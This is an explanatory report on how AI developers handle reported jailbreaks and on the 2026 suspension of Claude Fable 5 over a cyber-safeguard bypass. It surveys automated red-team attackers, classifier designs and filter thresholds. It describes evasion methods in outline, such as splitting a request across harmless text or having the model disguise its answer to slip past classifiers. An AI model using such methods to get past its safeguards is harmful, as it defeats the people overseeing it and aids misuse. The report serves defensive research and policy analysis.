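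Automated attackers can try more variations than people have patience for. Anthropic built one from a version of Opus 4.7 that follows harmful requests. It could exchange up to 400 turns with the target, break a task into small pieces and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media, it succeeded on 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic reports 73% for Opus 4.7. Many of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote computer, so the 5.4% figure is not an estimate of how often serious cyberattacks would succeed.

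The automated attacker's apparent advantage over the public, who managed two successes in about 100,000 attempts, may owe more to the test conditions than to skill at persuasion. Each of its runs could contain hundreds of messages, whereas people averaged one attempt every 36 seconds. It could also go back after a block, which the bounty's participants could not do. The published results don't include a fair comparison, which would give people and machines the same tasks, the same ability to go back and the same total number of messages. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* generated hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, but on a much broader set of harmful requests, so it doesn't provide that comparison either.

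The most successful approach on record combines human expertise with automation. The experts who found universal jailbreaks outside Anthropic's bounty used automated tools. People can still find problems that a fixed set of test prompts can't. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests may end up with safeguards tuned to those tests. During development and human testing, they also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Such a bug can keep even a perfect classifier from working, and developers who test the classifier by itself would miss it.

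## How a reported jailbreak changes a model's safeguards

Fixing a reported jailbreak usually takes a developer several steps. Staff first have to reproduce the jailbreak and decide how much it matters. They then usually generate many variants of it, train a classifier or the model itself to block them, and check that harmless requests still get through. After the update is released, they watch for people who have found a way around it. Any of these steps can fail, and blocking harmless requests is as much a failure as letting the jailbreak through.

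### Noticing and confirming a jailbreak

Developers hear about jailbreaks from people who report them, from public posts and from their own logs. For Fable 5, Anthropic takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne. In June 2026, it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But reports depend on goodwill. Someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak won't report it, and a hobbyist may prefer to post it for an audience.

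Logs record jailbreaks whether or not users choose to report them, but a filter doesn't recognise the jailbreaks that get past it, so the developer needs another way to spot them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for other firms' chatbots. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the ten most similar conversations in the filter's training data. A conversation counts as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training conversations. The software groups the unfamiliar conversations and shows a group to staff once it contains at least 30.

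The minimum of 30 keeps the workload down, but one careful attacker would never fill a group. Sangfor learned about most of the topics its filter missed from customers. A bank, for example, might notice that the filter let through requests for help with gambling.

Once staff know about a jailbreak, they have to reproduce it, and a screenshot often doesn't show enough for that. They need the whole conversation and the model version. They also need to try the jailbreak many times, because a tester who stops after a few failed attempts may wrongly close the report.

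Staff also have to judge whether the jailbreak gives anyone a dangerous ability. They can check by making the same request to weaker models, as Anthropic did with the report that led to Fable 5's suspension. Underrating a jailbreak leaves it unfixed, while overrating it may lead staff to rush out a fix that mostly inconveniences people with harmless requests.

### Fixing one prompt or a whole class

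The quickest fix is to block the exact text of the reported prompt, but this stops hardly anyone except people who copy it. When Shen and colleagues reworded old jailbreaks that had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5, many of them worked again.

A more lasting fix has to cover a class of prompts, and the examples a developer needs depend on the type of class. Ming and colleagues distinguish a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a forbidden request recast as role-play, from an unfamiliar harm in ordinary words. The first requires examples of the same disguise applied to many subjects, while the second requires examples of one subject in many wordings.

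In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence can generalise from very few examples. People had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, so the researchers asked whether a developer could instead respond fast enough to each new jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues used six attack strategies, including encoded requests and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that checked the user's input. They gave the defence a handful of successful attacks from each strategy, in some tests only one. A language model then summarised how each example worked and wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, 1,000 per strategy. The researchers call this step jailbreak proliferation. They trained the filter on the imitations and on harmless messages from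 WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Once the defence had one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by an average of 99.6%. The success rate of variants it had no example of, such as the same trick with another layer of disguise, fell by 93.6%. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would work about 3% of the time after a 93.6% reduction.

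Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the single examples, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. They also tried a defence that only matched patterns in the text, which quickly learned to stop attacks like the examples but did noticeably worse on the variants.

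The results probably overstate how well the defence works. The test used only attack strategies for which the defence had been given at least one example, so it doesn't measure protection against new strategies. The researchers also prepared the test attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting to the updated filter. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, but the check used WildChat, the same collection that supplied the harmless training messages. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned to recognise WildChat messages.

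### Learning from users' jailbreaks

Ordinary users' attempts can also become training data for the model itself. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To filter out plain harmful requests, they sent the messages to a model with only light safety training and kept the ones that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all.

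The researchers read roughly 200 prompts and named 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the rest, separating each request from its disguise and listing the tactics used. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. The users' prompts averaged 6.26 tactics each, while prompts from three automated attack methods averaged fewer than five. Amateurs were evidently a rich source of ideas, though the collection left out any jailbreak that the moderation tool failed to flag.

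Jiang and colleagues used the tactics to build a training set of 262,000 examples of four kinds:

- plain harmful requests
- plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- harmful requests disguised with between two and seven of the users' tactics
- harmless requests disguised in the same way

The disguised harmless requests look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. They proved essential. The researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on general material plus different parts of the set, and tested each version on new prompts:

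| Safety examples used in training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on plain requests did little to stop jailbreaks. Training only on harmful requests blocked nearly all of them, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled them. It had apparently learned to refuse requests because they were written like jailbreaks, as GPT-3.5 may have done by November 2023.

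The last column of the table shows why it matters to test a fix on disguised harmless requests as well as plain ones. The version with harmful examples does nearly as well on plain harmless requests as the version with all four kinds. A developer who tested only plain requests would have released it without noticing the problem.

The 1.7% is a best case because Jiang and colleagues generated the test prompts in the same way as the training data. On jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, the success rate fell from 66% without safety training to 14% after training on all four kinds of example. The test also contained only 250 disguised harmless requests, and Llama 2 is now an old model.

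### Classifiers trained from written rules

Data from past jailbreaks covers what people have already tried. For its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic starts from a constitution, a written set of rules about what the classifier should allow and block, and trains the classifier on artificial examples generated from those rules. Anthropic can therefore cover a subject before anybody has asked about it, and change the policy by rewriting the rules and training again. But if the artificial examples don't resemble what people really send, the classifier will make mistakes on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues list more representative training data among the improvements still to make.

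The version that Anthropic described in 2025 used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two ways around this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material so that the first classifier didn't block it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the second classifier couldn't interpret because it had no access to the question.

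Anthropic changed what the classifier has access to, rather than training the old classifiers on each new disguise. The new exchange classifier first checks the user's message. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks the answer together with the message, so a disguise that makes the answer look innocent by itself is less likely to work. This fixes a class of jailbreaks, but the single exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

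To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues first screened every exchange with a lighter classifier, which passed about 10% of them to the more compute-intensive one. The lighter classifier could be oversensitive because its false alarms only led to a second check. Together with other efficiency improvements, this cut computation to less than a fifth of the earlier amount.

In the version built for production, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. A probe costs almost nothing to run. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

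final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do.

Training the probe posed a problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to judge an answer that is still unfinished. A harmful answer may open with a paragraph that could just as well open a harmless one. If the training treated every word of a harmful exchange as harmful, it would penalise the probe for judging that opening correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give each position t in the text a weight:

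w(t) = exp(z(t) ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ τ) over all positions

Here z(t) is the averaged score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Training therefore depends mostly on positions where the probe detects strong signs of harm, and a harmless opening has little effect. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

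The four designs compare as follows, with the cost of the older pair set at 100:

| Design | Cost of computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in the refusal rate, which fell from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of that fall. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse 500.

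The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Used by itself, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so refusals could be a nuisance for biologists even if the rate across all users is negligible.

### What a tighter filter costs

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, it is easy to underestimate how many more harmless ones will be blocked.

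Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Then:

harmful requests caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter is right about 99% of the time in both groups, yet less than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. It also misses one harmful request.

Now suppose that a higher threshold would have caught only 90 harmful requests but blocked 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. The lower, stricter threshold catches nine more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, roughly 1,000 for each extra harmful request caught. Few people would accept blocking that many harmless requests to prevent insults, but many would if the nine requests were for help with a biological weapon. It therefore makes sense for a developer to use different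 thresholds for different subjects.

Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a large safety margin by setting a strict threshold. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, according to Anthropic. The safeguards therefore block much of the low-risk dual-use category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some benign requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

The margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and gives a certain harmful request an 80. A disguise that lowers the score by 15 points would get the request past a threshold of 70, but not past a threshold of 50. With the lower threshold, the disguise would still unblock a request that had scored 60, but most requests with that score are harmless. Many successful jailbreaks of such a system will therefore unblock only requests in the margin between 50 and 70.

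This protection inconveniences people whose harmless requests score between 50 and 70. Fable 5's fallback reduces the inconvenience, since the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. A new fix can still increase it. For example, the classifier Anthropic added in June 2026 to block one reported technique also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

### Releasing a fix and watching for the next jailbreak

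Training a filter to stop a new jailbreak may make it worse at stopping old ones, so developers need to test it against both before release. Ming and colleagues describe this stage at Sangfor in unusual detail. Since April 2026, the company has updated its filter mainly through a system of AI agents that writes the training examples, checks them and retrains the filter.

Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject, every harmless example is about that subject, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the whole subject. For instance, it has to allow a request for advice on how to stop gambling. The agents then test the current filter on the examples and keep every one it classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some that it already handles well.

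The easy examples matter because a filter tends to block either too much or too little when requests are unfamiliar. Before its updates, Sangfor's filter blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in a test but caught only 43% of the harmful requests about gambling. After retraining on the mixture, it caught 98.9% of the harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones. When retrained without the easy examples, it caught 89.9% and wrongly blocked 8.8%.

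Sangfor decides whether to release an update using F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests the filter catches with the share of blocked requests that are actually harmful. It releases the update if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the update scores below 90 on the new threat, the agents start again with fresh examples. An update that falls in between gets a second round of training. Because each update starts from the original model and uses the data kept from every earlier round, the company can discard a bad one without lasting damage.

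Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours of work dealing with each new threat by hand. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of which need a person. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a less widely used language. The models that write the examples were weak in such languages, so the process failed twice and the staff took over. The updated filter also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods that Ming and colleagues reproduced separately, so what it had learned was not limited to patterns in Sangfor's own traffic.

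These F1 scores would be much lower in ordinary traffic. Judging by the published rates, roughly half of the requests in the gambling test were harmful. If only 100 in a million requests were harmful, a filter with the same catch rate and false-positive rate would score about 1.3 instead of 98.6, because nearly everything it blocked would be harmless. F1 is therefore reasonable for comparing versions of a filter on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how many customers will complain about blocked requests.

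The automated process also can't catch jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation, because it handles only single requests and single exchanges. A person still has to confirm each new threat. The company keeps this step on purpose, because if the system trained itself on unchecked traffic, attackers could supply some of the training data and might teach the filter to accept something harmful. The process also works the same way whatever the operator counts as harm. One of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe is misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which is as much a political category as a safety one.

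Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response is suited to misuse in which each answer does limited harm and an attacker needs help over a long period. It is a poor defence if one answer could cause a disaster, because even a fix within a day may come too late.

People may try new jailbreaks on minor requests, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone uses them for something dangerous. If so, hobbyists give the developer an early warning. This may be the most direct way casual probing makes a model safer, but it works only if the developer notices the attempt and hostile users rely on similar techniques.

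### Loosening a filter or holding back a model

Developers also revise safeguards that block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it had found in testing that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Dangerous work in biology is hard to distinguish from medical research. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that a more precise classifier would take weeks or months, and holding the model back until then would have made users in every other field wait.

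In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules used to generate its training data, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company advised them. Staff then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

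Most of the benefit goes to people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and to healthcare professionals. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still of little use for professional biology. For such work, Anthropic is relying more on who the user is, through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

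The 85% drop in blocked requests doesn't by itself measure security. Suppose the old classifier had blocked 10,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The new one would block about 1,500, which might include all 50 harmful requests or only 30. Anthropic published no figure for harmful requests alongside the 85%. If it had only raised the threshold for blocking, more harmful requests would almost certainly get through. Better rules and training data can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through, because they help the classifier distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes the update as this kind of improvement, but the update also reduced the safety margin, which leaves less protection against disguised requests.

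By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

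In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. Holding back a release whose safeguards aren't ready follows from that view, so the pause does not mean that Anthropic has turned against developing such models.

It is unclear from the quoted passage what the classifiers were getting wrong. They may have missed too many harmful requests, or caught enough of them only by blocking more harmless ones than customers would tolerate. With Fable 5, Anthropic had handled an imprecise biology classifier by making it very broad and refining it after launch. This approach becomes less attractive as models get more capable, because each missed request can do more damage and the weaker model that answers blocked requests falls further behind.

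## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Users lost access to the model on the evening of 12 June 2026 and regained it on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new filter and promised to work more closely with the government. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the finding was and whether Anthropic had refused to deal with it.

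### A public claim and a private report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Within two days, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it, and Anthropic replied that the posts did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had gotten past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

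The point about authorship is plausible, since Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, but only Anthropic has the logs to confirm it. Not everyone accepted the denial. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already broken.

Amazon's researchers privately reported something narrower. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The better-documented accounts trace the shutdown order to Amazon's report alone, not to Pliny's separate jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* differs, saying that reports from both Amazon and another researcher, presumably Pliny, alarmed the administration. Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White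 House to shut down* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, attributed the finding to a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. That description fits Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but not a pseudonymous hacker.

### How the report reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. Amazon seems to have drawn a broader conclusion than the government, whose subsequent order covered only Anthropic's models.

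It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround. The evidence would be much stronger if the five companies had found it independently than if they had heard about it and called to express concern, and the Axios report supports only the second account.

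Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

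According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report can't have been the NSA's original reason for wanting them, though it may have persuaded others in the government. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

### The order of 12 June

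An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

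These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nolan cites Politico's report that Amodei spent several calls arguing the bypass was narrow. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have taken this for a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was correcting a mistake.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. The letter barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

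US rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

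### How dangerous the finding was

Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. These claims are the best argument for the order, because if a jailbreak gives access to everything a model can do, it matters little that the first few answers were unremarkable.

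Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, the night of the shutdown. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the vulnerabilities involved were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had published more detailed results. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, which the 12 June statement had not mentioned.

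These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for others to check, and no official has publicly disputed them. They are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws planted in it. Mythos stands out because it can find unknown flaws and combine several of them into an attack on its own, and a test on known and planted flaws can't show whether a jailbreak gives access to that ability.

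Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the only tests it describes are comparisons with weaker models. A direct test would have been to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. The government's worry had some basis, because a narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, for example, extended theirs from single questions to parts of an attack.

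### What outside experts concluded

Anthropic had given a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and wrote the company's post, and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris concluded that Amazon had not really bypassed a safeguard. In her view, the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it every day to find flaws in their own software, fix them and check the fixes. She also knows the history of such controls, having served on the US expert group that renegotiated an international agreement on "intrusion software". The agreement's broad 2013 wording had accidentally covered much ordinary defensive work.

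She argues persuasively that such help is valuable to defenders, but a list of a system's flaws also helps attackers. For that reason, Anthropic's own rules treat this sort of work as a grey area, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block some of it. By that standard, Amazon did get past a safeguard, although what it reached was probably not very dangerous.

Dozens of security professionals made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos led the group, according to SC Media. They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models, some of them Chinese, could reproduce what the jailbreak reports described. They warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders while doing little to stop attackers. They disagreed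 about whether governments should regulate AI at all, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, but wanted any controls to follow a scientific evaluation and a transparent process.

Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report when they signed, so the number of signatures adds less weight than it might seem to. The signatories could speak with authority about what other models do, since many of them use those models at work, but they could not independently say what Amazon had found.

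### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

Sacks wrote that the problem should be easy to fix, and that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic had fixed it. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials in the talks insisted on safeguards that could not be bypassed. A developer can block one reported technique within weeks, though many experts in AI security say that nobody knows how to make a model that resists every technique.

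Anthropic had said as much when it launched Fable 5, and it argued in its 12 June statement that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports it. Far more of 0DIN's known jailbreaks had worked on Anthropic's earlier models than on Fable 5, and the earlier models stayed on sale.

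A rule that any jailbreak is grounds for withdrawal would also penalise developers for testing. People find more jailbreaks the more closely they examine a model, so a company that invited outsiders to attack its model would be more likely to have it withdrawn than one that didn't. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official who complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen, but every company that has released a chatbot has done the same.

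The government did not stick to the stricter demand. It let Fable 5 return while Anthropic was still saying publicly that people would find more jailbreaks.

### The filter and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. Two days later, the talks were deadlocked and the controls were still in place. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

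Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since Anthropic knows who the Mythos users are. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the licence requirement was lifted only for organisations named in an annex to Lutnick's letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees.

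Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by 27 June, other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them. According to DW, his letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

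Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish a figure for variations on the technique, which is a serious gap because rewording has often revived jailbreaks that developers thought they had blocked.

In exchange, the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. Before the suspension, it had already given Fable 5 an unusually large safety margin, and users had complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been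 right about the harm to defenders but too pessimistic about blocking the technique.

The filter may also have added little security. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, an attacker may still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got. If Anthropic is right about the finding, the filter mostly inconveniences programmers. The filter is much more useful if the same technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, as the government feared.

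### What the government's own testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, could have settled much of this, but its view has been reported only secondhand. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios in July said that Anthropic came to Washington to show it had already resolved the problem, that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate, and that the company had to make further fixes.

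Both accounts could be true, since a tester might think Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than any other model's and still find that the first fix let too much through. But both sources had reasons to be selective. Anthropic was reassuring its customers, and the official was defending a shutdown of nearly three weeks. If government testers could still get past the first fix, the problem may have been more serious than Anthropic admitted. The official did not say what the testers tried or what they got from the model.

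CAISI was unlikely to clarify this itself. Administration officials had reportedly told it in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

The timing of the government's tests is also uncertain. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When a lawmaker pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said no interagency review took place, because this kind of letter doesn't require one. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the 90-minute deadline, so any tests of the jailbreak before the order must have been quick.

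### Acting on a single report

An official who hears about a jailbreak on a Thursday evening doesn't know whether it is narrow or the beginning of something worse. Waiting for certainty could be disastrous, while a shutdown is expensive but reversible. Let p be the probability that the technique unlocks the dangerous abilities, H the expected harm for each day that the model stays available if it does, and C the cost of each day offline. A shutdown is worthwhile if

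p × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 20 times C. A shutdown then makes sense if p is above 5%. After a credible warning from a large technology company, a reasonable estimate of p might be 10%, which would justify taking the model down. If tests then show that weaker models can do everything described in the warning, p might fall to 2%, and the model should go back online while the developer works on a fix.

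On this reasoning, the case for a shutdown depends heavily on how soon somebody runs the tests. Anthropic ran the most informative one quickly, and by the evening of 12 June it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. The government had good reason not to take the company's word, but its own testers could have repeated the comparison over the weekend. A brief pause is therefore much easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks, unless the government learned something in the meantime that it has not disclosed.

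Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would raise H considerably, because the harm might already have started. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their conversations.

The formula also includes only two choices, leaving the model up or taking it down. In principle, Anthropic could have sent nearly all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model for a few weeks, as it was already doing with biology. This would have annoyed many programmers, and a technique that gets past one filter might also get past a broader one. But people who used the model for anything else could have kept working, whereas the shutdown stopped automated work partway through a task.

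Export controls were poorly suited to this purpose. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Congress never designed the powers behind the order for publicly accessible AI systems, and that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Senator Mark Warner accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, but told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that companies would become less open with the government about their models.

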